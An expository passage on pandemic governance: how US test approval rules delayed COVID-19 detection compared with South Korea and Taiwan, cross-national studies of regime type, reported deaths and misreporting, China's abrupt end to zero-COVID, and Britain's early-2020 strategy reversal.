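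Researchers in Seattle were already collecting swabs from people with respiratory symptoms for the Seattle Flu Study. Scott Lindquist, an epidemiologist for Washington state, suggested checking the swabs for the new virus. The CDC and FDA refused to allow this, NPR reported. The researchers' test had no authorisation, and their laboratory had no certificate for testing patients.

The researchers went ahead anyway, and on 28 February they found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled to a country with a known outbreak or met a known patient. They sequenced the virus the next day and immediately shared the result with health agencies. Officials then changed the testing criteria to include people who had not travelled, and Washington state quickly introduced social distancing, according to *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* (Bedford, Greninger and colleagues, 2020).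 Santa Clara County in California had confirmed its first case of local spread on 27 February, according to *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19*.

Bedford and colleagues also estimated how long the virus had gone unnoticed. The virus picks up about two mutations a month, so the differences between samples indicate how long ago they had a common ancestor. Of 455 samples from the state, 384 belonged to one closely related group, whose common ancestor probably dated from 2 February and almost certainly from between 22 January and 10 February. The detection lag, counted from that ancestor, was about 26 days, with a range of 18 to 37. Infections in this group doubled about every 3.4 days.

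Lindquist told NPR that testing in the weeks after the state's first case, in January, would have been very helpful. But when the researchers later tested 5,270 samples the study had collected between 1 January and 20 February, all were negative. The earliest positive sample dated from 21 February, so with permission from the start, the study would probably have found the virus about a week sooner. That week still mattered, because infections quadruple in seven days at the estimated growth rate.

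The rules that the researchers broke existed because an uncertified laboratory may give patients wrong results, and because the participants had agreed to take part in research, not to receive a diagnosis. *Early Detection of Covid-19 through a Citywide Pandemic Surveillance Platform* (Chu, Englund and colleagues, 2020) states that an ethics board later allowed the study to report results to participants and health authorities. In February, the American system lacked a quick way to make such an exception.

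### The rule change of 29 February

On 24 February, the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let some public health laboratories use their own tests. Two days later, the FDA allowed laboratories to leave out the component of the CDC's test that had caused most of the trouble, and by 28 February the CDC had sent out working kits. On 29 February, the FDA announced that qualified laboratories could use their own tests once they had checked the tests and notified the agency. They then had 15 business days to apply for authorisation.

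The correction came 19 days after the first reports of the fault and eight days after the FDA learned how few laboratories were testing. Seven laboratories had notified the FDA within a week, 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May.

| | Taiwan | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case | 21 January | 20 January | 20 January |
| First test | Government kit, in development in January | Private kit, approved 4 February | CDC kit, authorised 4 February; working replacement by 28 February |
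| Second authorised test | – | 12 February | 29 February |
| Early testing | 9 suspected cases by 16 January | About 10,000 people a day within weeks | A few dozen tests a day at the CDC in February |
| People tested by mid-March | – | More than 290,000 | 71,000 |
| People tested by about 20 March | – | More than 300,000, or 1 in 170 | About 170,000, or 1 in 1,900 |

Test counts are a poor measure of Taiwan's early response, which relied heavily on border checks and quarantine. The testing gap between South Korea and the United States was already narrowing in March. South Korea had tested about 26 times as many people per capita by the middle of the month, and about 11 times as many by 20 March.

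Faster approval also allowed unreliable tests onto the market. On 16 March the FDA allowed companies to sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without authorisation. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on sale, and some were unreliable. On 4 May the FDA again required manufacturers to apply for authorisation. South Korea's cross-checking suggests a better way to use many suppliers, which is to have one body test all their products against the same standard.

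### A monopoly inside a distributed system

The United States had many independent bodies that could detect the fault in the test kit and speak about it. Laboratories reported the fault, journalists asked how many laboratories were testing, and the laboratories' association lobbied for a change. But none of them could lawfully replace the kit with a test of their own. A single faulty kit therefore held up testing across most of the country, even though other laboratories had the skill to make another test.

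South Korea briefly faced the same danger, because it relied on one approved kit until 12 February. A contaminated batch in that first week would have delayed testing there too, though probably for less time, because several other companies were already developing kits with the government's help.

Independent bodies also caused some of the American delay. On 13 February, the health secretary announced that five cities would look for hidden cases by testing patients with mild symptoms, and the government later added a sixth. Five weeks after planning began, only one city had any results. The faulty kits, shipping arrangements, and disputes between state and federal officials all contributed. In Los Angeles, one hospital's board objected to taking part because it feared that people would avoid a hospital linked to the virus. San Francisco never started the programme. As in the Dutch Republic,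 the plan depended on the consent of many bodies, and a command centre like Taiwan's might have moved faster.

The inspector general's recommendations included a national testing strategy, because the government had no plan in case the CDC's test failed. More central direction could well have helped, for example by giving the CDC's small laboratory more staff and getting virus samples to other developers. But a stronger agency that still relied on a single kit would have been just as vulnerable to contamination. South Korea's central direction worked because officials brought in other manufacturers before anyone knew whether the first kit would succeed.

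### Experience, geography and scale

Experience with earlier epidemics explains part of the difference. Taiwan had used fever scanners at its airports since SARS. In South Korea, three of the five companies with approved test products by mid-April had received government research funding since MERS, according to *Searching for Digital Technologies in Containment and Mitigation Strategies*. But experience was not enough. China had suffered more from SARS than any other country, yet its reporting network failed in Wuhan. The United States also had an emergency approval law, which it had passed in 2004 and used against the Zika virus.

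Geography and language both helped Taiwan. As an island, it can check nearly everyone who arrives. It closed its border in some form one day after China's first reported case, compared with an average of about 50 days in 49 other countries and territories, according to *Suppression of the alpha, delta, and omicron variants of SARS-Cov-2 in Taiwan*. Taiwanese officials could also read the leaked messages themselves and knew that people in China commonly used "atypical pneumonia" to mean SARS. Taiwan's speed on 31 December is therefore weak evidence about how well another democracy with a command centre would have done. However, neither geography nor language explains why the United States had only one authorised test for most of February.

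The size of the United States made testing harder, because travellers could bring the virus to many cities at once and officials had to supply more than 100 laboratories. But size cannot explain why the CDC ran only a few dozen tests a day for the whole country, since a larger country also has more laboratories. South Korea's high test totals were partly due to its large outbreak in February, which gave officials more people to trace and test. The dates when South Korea approved its tests are better evidence than the totals, because the government had already recruited the companies when it knew of only four cases.

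Comparing the United States before and after 29 February avoids most of these problems, since its geography, size and experience stayed the same. The number of public health laboratories able to test rose from 12 to 31 in about a week, according to Fortune (2020). But that rise came mostly from the CDC's repaired kits, which reached laboratories at almost the same time as the new rule. The 245 laboratories that later used the rule are clearer evidence that the approval process had been limiting the supply of tests, though many of them might not have had a test ready in February.

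## Speed, deaths and false figures across countries

Wuhan, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States are too few cases to settle how much a country's form of government matters, so researchers have compared more than 150 countries. Their comparisons can test the predictions that governments facing few checks act sooner and hide bad news more often.

Most of this research uses ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg in which country experts score political institutions. Its electoral democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and covers free elections, the right to vote, and freedom of association and expression. In 2019 Saudi Arabia scored 0.02 and Denmark 0.91. A low score corresponds roughly to high political centralization. The index does not measure administrative centralization, so it puts South Korea and the United States in the same group even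 though they organised testing very differently.

### How soon governments acted

The Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker is a daily record of government policies from 1 January 2020. Researchers gave each policy a level. For public events, 0 means no cancellations, 1 means the government recommended cancelling them, and 2 means it required cancellation. They also combined the policies into indices from 0 to 100, including a stringency index for lockdown-style rules.

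Schmotz and Tansey (2023), in *Regime type and decisive responses to Covid-19*, used the tracker to compare 186 countries up to June 2021. They expected democracies to be slower to restrict people's freedom and faster to support their incomes. They examined eight kinds of restriction, from school closures to limits on foreign travel, and three kinds of economic support.

Their method, event history analysis, compares governments day by day. Suppose 50 democracies and 50 autocracies still have their schools open on 10 March, and five of the democracies and ten of the autocracies close them that day. The chance of closing that day is 10% for the democracies and 20% for the autocracies, so the ratio between the two, called the hazard ratio, is 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that neither group tends to act sooner. The model combines such comparisons over the whole period. Unlike an average of the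 days each government took to act, this method can include governments that never acted. It can also account for daily changes in infection numbers.

Schmotz and Tansey measured time from 30 January 2020, when the WHO declared an international emergency. They compared liberal democracies with three less democratic groups: electoral democracies, which hold free elections but have weaker courts or civil liberties; electoral autocracies, whose elections are not free and fair; and closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections. They treated light and strict versions of a policy as separate outcomes. Their controls included national income, government effectiveness, infections and deaths so far, hospital beds, population and the restrictions already in force.

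Most of the differences were small and not statistically significant. For economic support, almost all the hazard ratios were close to 1. The few exceptions among the restrictions were mixed. All three less democratic groups appeared slower than liberal democracies to require the cancellation of public events, while closed autocracies were faster to order strict workplace closures. Schmotz and Tansey ran 3,696 versions of the analysis, with different starting dates, measures of democracy and controls, and the overall result held. Autocracies were also no slower to lift restrictions, though many countries still had them in place when the data ended.

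Some earlier research had found autocracies faster. Piazza and Stronko (2020), in *Democrats, Authoritarians, and the Coronavirus*, counted the days from a country's first reported case to its strictest policies. Authoritarian governments reached their strictest policies sooner, although those policies were no stricter than democracies'. But a government that misses or conceals its first cases looks faster on this measure, because the count starts late. The measure also makes a government look slower if it acts early and then keeps tightening its rules. Schmotz and Tansey avoid the distortion from hidden cases by using a fixed starting date.

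Their own analysis could have missed a modest difference in how fast regimes acted, so it does not prove that the speeds were the same. Adjusting for government effectiveness could also hide part of a regime's influence, if the regime makes the government effective.

Counting from the WHO's emergency declaration on 30 January measures how fast governments restricted people's lives once the danger was public. It cannot measure how fast the outbreak was detected, notified or disclosed, because those delays came before Wuhan's lockdown, which had begun a week earlier.

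The tracker records the rules governments issued, but not whether people obeyed them or whether they suited the country, so it doesn't show how effective a response was. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan the day before the tracker's first entry. India's lockdown counts as strict, despite the harm to migrant labourers that Sen criticised.

Even so, the result weakens part of the argument for a single authority. Democracies have more bodies that can block a decision, but these bodies had little measurable effect on when restrictions began. Schmotz and Tansey suggest that the pressure of the crisis outweighed the usual incentives and led governments to depart from their normal procedures. If so, the finding may not apply to a danger that few people can see, because courts, legislatures and lobbyists would feel less pressure to give way.

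### The autocratic advantage in official figures

Cassan and Van Steenvoort (2021), in *Political regime and COVID 19 death rate*, found that after a year democracies had officially reported 3.7 times as many COVID-19 deaths per person as autocracies, a difference of about 42 per 100,000 people. The gap opened in the first 25 to 50 days of a country's outbreak and began to widen sharply after about eight months.

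However, countries with capable governments also reported more deaths. *COVID-19 and the state* (2021) noted that the countries with the best reputations for health security had reported the most deaths. The Loop's *Headline data suggests low-income states are coping better with the pandemic* pointed out that countries with the weakest state institutions had, on average, the lowest measured rates of infection and death. Burundi was the poorest of the 155 countries compared in *The politics of COVID-19* (Landman and Smallman-Raynor, 2023), and its reported death rate for 2020 and 2021 rounds to zero. Countries with weak institutions probably reported fewer deaths because many went uncounted, not because those institutions protected people from the virus.

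Cassan and Van Steenvoort set out three explanations for the low figures in autocracies. Each predicts a different result when researchers adjust for other differences between countries.

| Explanation | Why autocracies report fewer deaths | What should happen to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | They restrict contact between people more effectively | It survives adjustment for country characteristics but disappears after adjustment for policy |
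| Misreporting | They hide deaths | It survives both adjustments |
| Other differences | They have younger populations, for example, or test less | It disappears after adjustment for country characteristics |

More than one explanation can be true. To separate them, Cassan and Van Steenvoort used daily figures from 137 countries over 352 days, and started each country's clock when it passed 0.4 reported cases per 100,000 people. In simplified form, their equation for country c on day t is:

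reported deaths(c, t) = β(t) × democracy(c) + controls + a constant for each country

β(t) measures how much reported deaths on day t rise with each extra point on a democracy scale from −10 to 10. Cassan and Van Steenvoort estimated it three times, first without controls for country characteristics or policy. They then added controls for income, hospital beds, the share of people aged 65 or over, population density, air pollution, location and other characteristics. Finally, they added the stringency index from 15 days earlier, because restrictions take about two weeks to affect deaths.

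Adjusting for country characteristics removed almost all of the early gap. Adjusting for policy as well changed very little, so the results gave little support to the efficiency explanation. But about 200 days into the outbreak, a gap reappeared that neither adjustment removed, as the misreporting explanation predicts.

Cassan and Van Steenvoort released an earlier draft in January 2021 that covered only the first 50 days. In it, they concluded that differences between the countries explained the whole gap. The most important differences were in location and in the share of people likely to die if infected, which depended partly on age. They changed their conclusion once they had a full year of data.

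They also estimated the number of hidden deaths by asking how many each country would have reported if it had scored 10 for democracy:

corrected deaths = reported deaths × (1 + β(t) × (10 − democracy score))

If β(t) were 0.05, for example, the correction would multiply the reported deaths of a country with a score of −7 by 1.85. Across the sample, it added about 400,000 deaths, or 13% of the total at the time.

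The estimate is fragile because it counts all the remaining difference as misreporting. An autocracy that enforced the same rules more strictly could have had fewer deaths, and the formula would count the lives it saved as hidden deaths. The formula also fails for the worst cases, because a government that reports no deaths still has none after the correction. Cassan and Van Steenvoort say that their results suggest manipulation but do not prove it. A stronger test needs a count of deaths that does not depend on how a government defines COVID-19.

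### Excess deaths as a check

Excess deaths are deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. They include people who died of COVID-19 without being tested, whatever cause is on the death certificate. They are also harder to falsify. The Cato Institute (2023) observed that even countries with weak institutions record a death in many independent registers, so falsifying the national total would require many institutions to cooperate. No comparable record exists for AI incidents.

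A government can still refuse to publish its totals. Turkey stopped publishing them during the pandemic, and Belarus stopped in June 2020. Hackers later obtained Belarusian passport data, which suggested that excess deaths between March 2020 and March 2021 were about 14 times the official COVID-19 toll (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022, *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*).

Countries can undercount deaths without meaning to. Peru at first counted a COVID-19 death only if the person had tested positive, and it had few tests. When it widened the definition to include people with symptoms and known contacts, its toll rose from 69,342 to 180,764, close to the estimates of excess deaths. Peru, a democracy, published the correction. Russia's official definition required an autopsy to confirm COVID-19 as the main cause of death. By November 2020, excess deaths in the state's own data implied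 a toll three times the official one, but Russia did not change its official count.

An invented country of 10 million people shows how to read such figures.

| | Deaths in 2020 |
|---|---|
| All causes | 115,000 |
| Expected from earlier years | 100,000 |
| Excess deaths | 15,000 |
| COVID-19 deaths the government reported | 5,000 |
| Gap between excess and reported deaths | 10,000 |

The 15,000 excess deaths are three times the reported toll of 5,000, a gap of 100 deaths per 100,000 people, but the government has not necessarily hidden 10,000 deaths. Suppose that overcrowded hospitals led to 3,000 extra deaths from heart attacks and other causes, while social distancing prevented 2,000 deaths from flu and traffic accidents. COVID-19 then killed 14,000 people (15,000 − 3,000 + 2,000), 9,000 more than the official toll. If 6,000 of those 9,000 were never tested because the country had too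 few tests, officials can have hidden at most 3,000 deaths.

### What the gap reveals about misreporting

Researchers rarely have the numbers to make these subtractions for a country. Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does ‘Data fudging’ explain the autocratic advantage?*, used statistical controls instead. They took the WHO's monthly estimates of excess deaths for March 2020 to December 2021 and subtracted each country's official COVID-19 deaths. They then tested whether the gap varied with V-Dem's liberal democracy score, which also takes account of courts, civil liberties and limits on the executive.

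Each control accounts for an innocent reason for a gap. The reported infection rate, the median age and the vaccination rate reflect how severe the outbreak was and how much pressure it put on hospitals. Income per person is a rough measure of the quality of health care. The strictness of restrictions in the previous month and an adjustment for the season in each hemisphere account for the disappearance of flu. A World Bank rating of government effectiveness accounts for officials who want to count deaths accurately but can't.

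The results are more reliable for the 93 countries that published total deaths. Neumayer and Plümper also analysed a larger group of 158, using the WHO's statistical estimates where totals were missing. The table gives the estimated difference in monthly deaths per 100,000 people between a country with the highest possible democracy score and one with the lowest.

| | 93 countries | 158 countries |
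|---|---|---|
| Official COVID-19 deaths | 4.5 more | 3.6 more |
| Excess deaths | 10.7 fewer | 5.3 fewer |
| Gap between them | 15.1 smaller | 8.9 smaller |

No country has the highest or lowest possible democracy score. Neumayer and Plümper estimate that the gap differs by 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people a month between the most and least democratic countries that exist. In a country of 50 million people, that is 6,350 deaths a month.

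The evidence for a larger gap in autocracies is strong in both groups of countries. The evidence that democracies had fewer excess deaths is much weaker. It is barely statistically significant among the 93 countries and not significant among the 158. It also depends on comparing countries with the same *reported* infection rate. An autocracy that detects few of its infections will be matched with democracies that had smaller outbreaks, so its excess deaths will look unusually high. A lack of tests could also inflate the gap by leaving infections undetected, and the rating of government effectiveness only partly corrects for this. The results are therefore better evidence of misreporting than of a higher death toll in autocracies.

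Neumayer and Plümper removed each country in turn and re-estimated the effect of democracy to find out which countries drove the result. Removing Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia or Serbia weakened the effect, so these countries probably misreported. The method cannot prove that any particular government lied, although Neumayer and Plümper considered the fabrication in Belarus obvious without it. Belarus never reported more than 11 deaths in a day before 18 August 2021.

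Neumayer and Plümper argue that elected leaders also want their record to look good but have less opportunity to falsify it. Health agencies in democracies usually collect data independently of the government, and journalists can expose irregularities. Autocrats also depend less on protecting the general population. Officials can lower the death count by defining a COVID-19 death narrowly, without inventing numbers. Wuhan's market rule had similarly kept the case count low.

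False figures can make an epidemic worse. People who think the virus kills few of those it infects take fewer precautions, and governments have less reason to impose restrictions. The gap also does not show who falsified the figures, because local officials may have misled the national government as well as the public, as in Wuhan.

### Tests for irregular daily figures

Another way to detect manipulation is to look for patterns in the daily reports that a real epidemic would be unlikely to produce. This method does not need an estimate of excess deaths, so it avoids having to separate COVID-19 deaths from deaths with other causes.

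One such test uses Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. Digit d should come first with a frequency of log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. Steady exponential growth produces this pattern. A count that doubles every week takes a full week to go from 100 to 200, but only about a day to go from 900 to 1,000, so more of its daily values begin with 1. The test computes running totals of the observed and predicted shares from digit 1 to digit 9, then finds the largest difference between them at any digit.

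Neumayer and Plümper warn against relying on the Benford's law test. It works well only if the largest number is about 10,000 times the smallest, and daily deaths in most countries vary far less than that. Belarus reported at most 11 deaths a day, so its figures could not follow Benford's law whether they were true or false.

Another test is whether the figures vary too little. If a country averages 100 deaths a day and the deaths occur independently, the daily count will typically vary by about ten in either direction by chance alone. Weekend reporting delays and local outbreaks add more variation. A week of 99, 101, 100, 102, 98, 100 and 101 deaths would therefore be suspicious. Knutsen and Kolvani note that official figures in some Russian regions stayed flat for weeks.

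Both tests point to more manipulation in autocracies. In data from up to 201 states, mostly for 2020 and 2021, a rise of 0.1 on the electoral democracy index was associated with a 2.3% smaller departure from Benford's law and a 3.5% lower score for suspicious smoothness. The same rise was associated with a 5.8% lower ratio of excess to reported deaths, with a likely range of 1.9% to 9.5%. These results adjust for the health system, the government's ability to collect statistics, and the population's vulnerability to the virus. The result for the ratio also held with three other sets of excess-death estimates, and without five island states that had fewer deaths than expected.

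Irregular figures can also have innocent explanations. An overwhelmed health agency might estimate its daily totals or spread a backlog evenly over several days. A careful falsifier could also produce numbers that pass both tests. But these errors differ from those that affect excess deaths, so it matters that all three methods point the same way.

Democracy accounted for about 12% of the variation in undercounting that the analysis could explain, less than the capacity of the health system (31%) or the population's vulnerability (28%). Much of the gap between official and excess deaths would probably remain even if every government were honest.

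### Democracy combined with a capable state

An accurate death toll requires officials who can count deaths and leaders willing to publish the count. Knutsen and Kolvani therefore studied democracy together with state capacity, the ability of state institutions to carry out policies across a country's territory even when people resist. They measured capacity mainly by V-Dem's rating of how impartially public officials follow the law. They used The Economist's estimates of excess deaths up to September 2021, which covered up to 175 of the countries in their study.

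The 91 more democratic countries reported an average of 116 deaths per 100,000 people, and the 81 more autocratic ones reported 39. But an estimated 51 deaths per 100,000 went unreported in the democracies, compared with 152 in the autocracies. Including these brings the totals to about 167 and 191, so the autocracies' advantage disappears.

After Knutsen and Kolvani adjusted for income, age, life expectancy and population, democracy on its own had no clear relationship with excess deaths, but state capacity had a large one. A country with the highest score for impartial administration had about 320 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 than a country with the lowest. Underreporting was lower in countries with more democracy or more state capacity. The difference between the two ends of the scale was about 150 deaths per 100,000 for democracy and about 190 for capacity.

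Democracy and state capacity also reinforced each other. Democracy was associated with fewer excess deaths only in countries with at least a moderately capable state, about the level of Mexico or Poland. In the weakest states, it may have been associated with more deaths. State capacity made no clear difference in the most autocratic countries, perhaps because a capable civil service can carry out a cover-up as well as good policies. It was associated with fewer deaths and better reporting only in countries at least about as democratic as Iraq or Pakistan.

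The measure of capacity is imperfect because it partly measures honesty. An official who follows the law impartially is less likely to falsify a death certificate, however well funded the office is. This overlap is less of a concern because Knutsen and Kolvani got similar results with a broader index of state capacity once they included their controls. With another set of excess-death figures, however, capacity was no longer significantly related to underreporting.

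State capacity is also different from administrative centralization, because a country can have capable officials in a single national agency or in dozens of independent local ones. The finding is therefore evidence for competent public bodies, but not for any particular number of them.

### Studies that disagree, and the role of trust

Landman and Smallman-Raynor also found that, in simple comparisons, all five of V-Dem's main democracy indices were strongly related to reported deaths in 2020 and 2021, but none was significantly related to estimated excess deaths. In their fuller model, the factors that predicted excess deaths included an older population, a lower income and the region of the world. Together, these factors explained only 29% of the differences between countries.

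*Authoritarian and democratic states*, by Ha et al., is more favourable to autocracies. By 10 December 2020, the end of the study period and before vaccines were available, autocracies had reported an average of 33 deaths per million people and democracies 165, although their rules were almost equally strict. Strict rules also appeared to go with better results in autocracies. Using WHO estimates of excess deaths for 2020 instead of official deaths gave similar results, so misreporting cannot easily explain the findings.

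Age might explain the apparent early advantage of autocracies. Ha et al. adjusted for population, density, income and earlier epidemics, but not for the share of older people, which was among the most important differences in Cassan and Van Steenvoort's data for the early months. Cause and effect are also unclear. Stricter rules went with more infections in the data, probably because governments tightened them when outbreaks got worse, and Ha et al. acknowledge that their method cannot separate this from the effect of the rules. Their result is weak evidence that autocracies had an early advantage, though it is a reason not to rule one out.

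Trust may also explain differences between countries. People who trust their government and each other may follow advice without much enforcement, under any kind of regime. According to the Niskanen Center, an American research organisation, an article in the medical journal The Lancet found that trust played an important role and state capacity only a small one. The centre's own analysis, which used later data on underreported deaths, also found that trust was important but found a larger role for state capacity.

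Ha et al., by contrast, found no evidence that trust in government changed how well restrictions worked. Surveys of trust are hard to compare across regimes, since people in an autocracy may be afraid to tell an interviewer that they distrust the government. Trust may also depend on whether a government has been honest in the past. If so, a study that adjusts for trust will leave some of the benefit of honest reporting out of its estimate.

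### Missing countries and modelled deaths

The countries with the least reliable records often matter most for the comparison. Poor countries, which are more often autocratic, are underrepresented among those that publish total deaths. Estimates for the rest come from models, which can build in the pattern researchers are looking for. The Economist's model uses 121 indicators, a few of which measure democracy and freedom of expression, so its estimates for countries without death records may depend partly on their type of government. The WHO's model uses official COVID-19 deaths as an input, so it probably underestimates excess deaths in countries that hide COVID-19 deaths. That would make Neumayer and Plümper's estimate for the larger group of countries too low.

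There are also few wealthy autocracies to compare with wealthy democracies, and some have unusually few old people. In 2020 only 1.3% of people in the United Arab Emirates were 65 or older, compared with 28% in Japan. Statistical controls can adjust for such a difference only by assuming that age has much the same effect everywhere. The finding that democracy saves lives in capable states therefore depends on a small number of capable autocracies, such as Singapore.

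China is the most important case, but these studies cannot settle it. It had no public series of total deaths that researchers could use as they used other countries' records. The studies also end in 2021, so they cover the period when strict controls kept China's reported deaths very low, but not the wave of infections after it dropped those controls in the winter of 2022–23.

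## Changing a failing policy in China and Britain

A government that responds well at first can do badly later if it keeps a policy that has stopped working. China's strict COVID-19 controls kept deaths low for almost three years. The government kept the controls through most of 2022, after a more contagious variant had made them far more burdensome, and then dropped them with little preparation. Britain started March 2020 with a plan that was too weak and replaced it within three weeks, but the virus was widespread by then.

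### What zero-COVID achieved

After the Wuhan lockdown, China tried to end every outbreak, a policy known as zero-COVID. Officials quarantined travellers and patients' contacts, and tested and locked down whole districts or cities when cases appeared. By the end of 2021, mainland China had reported fewer than 5,000 COVID-19 deaths, compared with more than 800,000 in the United States.

Official Chinese figures deserve suspicion, but independent evidence also points to few deaths. In *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Huang, Li and Yin (2023) tracked searches for mourning and funeral terms on Baidu, China's leading search engine. They estimated that about 1.48 million fewer people died between January 2020 and November 2022 than would have in normal times. Even after counting deaths in the wave that followed, they estimated 767,000 fewer deaths than normal.

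The method is rough, and the net figure depends on a low estimate of deaths in that last wave. On the other hand, Huang, Li and Yin compared the pandemic with normal years in China. An uncontrolled epidemic in 2020, before vaccines, would have pushed deaths far above normal, so zero-COVID probably saved many more people than their figures suggest. It also gave the country time to vaccinate, and one billion people were fully vaccinated by September 2021 (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID*).

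### What Omicron changed

The Omicron variant, which spread around the world from late 2021, was much more contagious than earlier ones. Outbreaks in China became more frequent, and officials had to lock down more people to end them. Shanghai's lockdown began in stages on 28 March 2022 and confined most of the city's 25 million people until 1 June. Many residents struggled to get food or medical care.

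Lifting the controls was also dangerous, because few people in China had ever caught the virus and many old people had little protection from vaccines. CoronaVac was one of China's main vaccines, and before Omicron two doses lowered the risk of death among people aged 80 or over by about 55%. Vaccines of this type worked less well against Omicron. The government authorised foreign mRNA vaccines only for expatriates. In March 2022 about half of people aged 80 or over had received two doses, and about a fifth had received a third dose. Hong Kong had similar gaps in vaccination, and Omicron killed about 9,000 people there in the first months of that year, most of them old and not fully vaccinated.

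Fung and colleagues recount that in May 2022 a team of modellers forecast 1.55 million deaths within six months if China let Omicron spread, and recommended reopening gradually. Continuing the lockdowns for some months could have been reasonable if officials had used the time to give old people boosters. But by late November, eight months after the Shanghai lockdown began, only about 40% of people aged 80 or over had received a third dose. Failing to correct the vaccination programme probably caused more deaths than the delay in ending lockdowns.

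### An abrupt exit

The government first relaxed its rules slightly on 11 November. Among other changes, it cut the time that patients' contacts had to spend in quarantine centres from seven days to five, and stopped tracing the contacts of contacts. On 24 November a fire in a block of flats killed ten people in Urumqi, where some areas had been under lockdown for more than three months. Many people said the restrictions had trapped the residents, which officials denied. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and some protesters called on Xi Jinping to resign.

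On 7 December the government ended most of the policy. It let people with mild infections stay at home, dropped most testing requirements and limited lockdowns to small areas.

The first relaxation came two weeks before the protests, so they cannot have started the change, though they may have hastened the second relaxation. Omicron was also spreading across the country despite the controls, so the leadership may have abandoned rules it could no longer enforce. These pressures came within weeks of each other, and nobody can say which mattered most without access to the leadership's discussions.

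Officials announced a new drive to vaccinate people over 80 on 29 November, only eight days before the main reopening. The wave of infections came in midwinter, when hospitals are busiest. Pharmacies ran out of fever medicine, and hospitals and crematoria filled up. Surveillance data suggest that about nine in ten people caught the virus between mid-December and mid-January.

### Deaths in the winter of 2022–23

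China CDC reported about 81,000 COVID-19 deaths between 9 December and 30 January. It counted only people who died in hospital, and the government did not release the national death registrations needed to calculate excess deaths directly. So researchers had to estimate both how many people died and how many would have died anyway. Fung and colleagues reviewed four national estimates.

| Method | People and months covered | Excess deaths | Range |
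|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for mourning and funeral terms | All ages, December to February | 713,000 | – |
| Obituaries from academic institutions | City residents, December and January | 917,000 | 425,000 to 1.45 million |
| National survey asking about deaths in the family | All ages, December and January | 1.35 million | – |
| University obituaries combined with searches | Aged 30 or over, December and January | 1.87 million | 0.71 to 4.43 million |

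Xiao and colleagues (2023) made the highest estimate, in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy*. They measured the rise in deaths from obituaries at three universities, two in Beijing and one in Heilongjiang, and used search data to estimate the rise in other provinces. All four methods have serious weaknesses. University staff get better health care than most people in China, the poorest families make fewer internet searches, and Baidu's share of searches changes from month to month. Fung and colleagues rated all four studies at high risk of bias.

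Other researchers modelled the spread of the virus and applied a death rate to the infections. Du, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023*, estimated 1.41 million deaths this way, with a range of 1.14 to 1.73 million. A projection that used death rates from Hong Kong and South Korea was much lower, at between 153,000 and 249,000 deaths.

Death registers from parts of Shanghai provide the most reliable evidence. One district recorded 20,990 deaths between 7 December and 23 February, compared with the roughly 7,650 that researchers expected. The excess of more than 13,000 is about a sixth of the official national toll of 81,000. Shanghai has an unusually old population, so its rate cannot be applied nationally. Still, a national toll of around a million or more fits the evidence much better than the official figure. Leaving out everyone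 who died at home would by itself produce a large undercount, so the gap does not prove that officials invented figures.

### Britain's first plan

Britain had to correct its policy in the opposite direction, from light restrictions to strict ones. The government first planned to contain outbreaks by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. If that failed, it would slow the epidemic so that hospitals could cope, according to BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*.

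By early March officials thought containment was unlikely to succeed. In a paper for ministers, later released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), they proposed to delay the peak until after the winter, flatten it, and limit infections among vulnerable people. People with symptoms would isolate first, then their households, and later people over 70 and others at high risk would reduce their contacts. Officials expected the three measures to cut deaths by 35% to 50%, according to a copy of the paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

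Whether that was enough depended on how many people would die without any measures. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London who advised the government, explained the calculation in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). If each patient infects at least 2.5 others and nobody is immune, more than 80% of people will catch the virus in an uncontrolled epidemic. Ferguson put the share of infected people who die at 0.9% to 1%. For about 67 million people, the middle of that range gives:

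67 million × 0.8 × 0.0095 ≈ 510,000 deaths

Cutting the deaths from an uncontrolled epidemic by 35% to 50% would still have left between 255,000 and 330,000. If the virus had killed only 0.1% of those it infected, an uncontrolled epidemic would have caused about 50,000 deaths, and flattening the peak would have been a more reasonable plan.

### Three weeks in March

The government's scientific advisory group, SAGE, first met about the virus on 22 January, according to Hallett's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025). The next day, Ferguson's team told the government that each patient was probably infecting two or three others. On 2 March an official committee of modellers warned of more than 500,000 deaths, according to Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists*.

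Ministers kept to the plan for another two weeks, partly because of scientific advice. According to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*, government scientists underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and advised waiting until nearer the peak to introduce restrictions, to help build herd immunity. Herd immunity is the point at which so many people are immune that an epidemic shrinks by itself.

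The government also argued that people would tire of restrictions if they began too early. Pagel's *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic* recounts that hundreds of behavioural scientists signed an open letter questioning the evidence for this "behavioural fatigue". But SAGE did not recommend a lockdown until days before it began, so ministers were not simply ignoring their advisers.

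The plan began to collapse on Friday 13 March. At a meeting of scientific advisers, an official from the prime minister's office wrote "WE ARE NOT READY" in a notepad. Over the weekend Boris Johnson, the prime minister, met a few advisers to work out a new strategy. On one whiteboard they drew a graph showing more than 100,000 people dying in hospital corridors.

On 16 March the government asked people to avoid non-essential contact and work from home if they could. The same day, Imperial College published a report predicting up to 250,000 deaths without stronger measures. According to the New Statesman, the usual explanation for the reversal is this report and public revulsion at the government's apparent readiness to let tens of thousands die. The notes from 13 and 14 March suggest officials had turned against the plan before the report came out, though Ferguson's team was also advising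 them privately.

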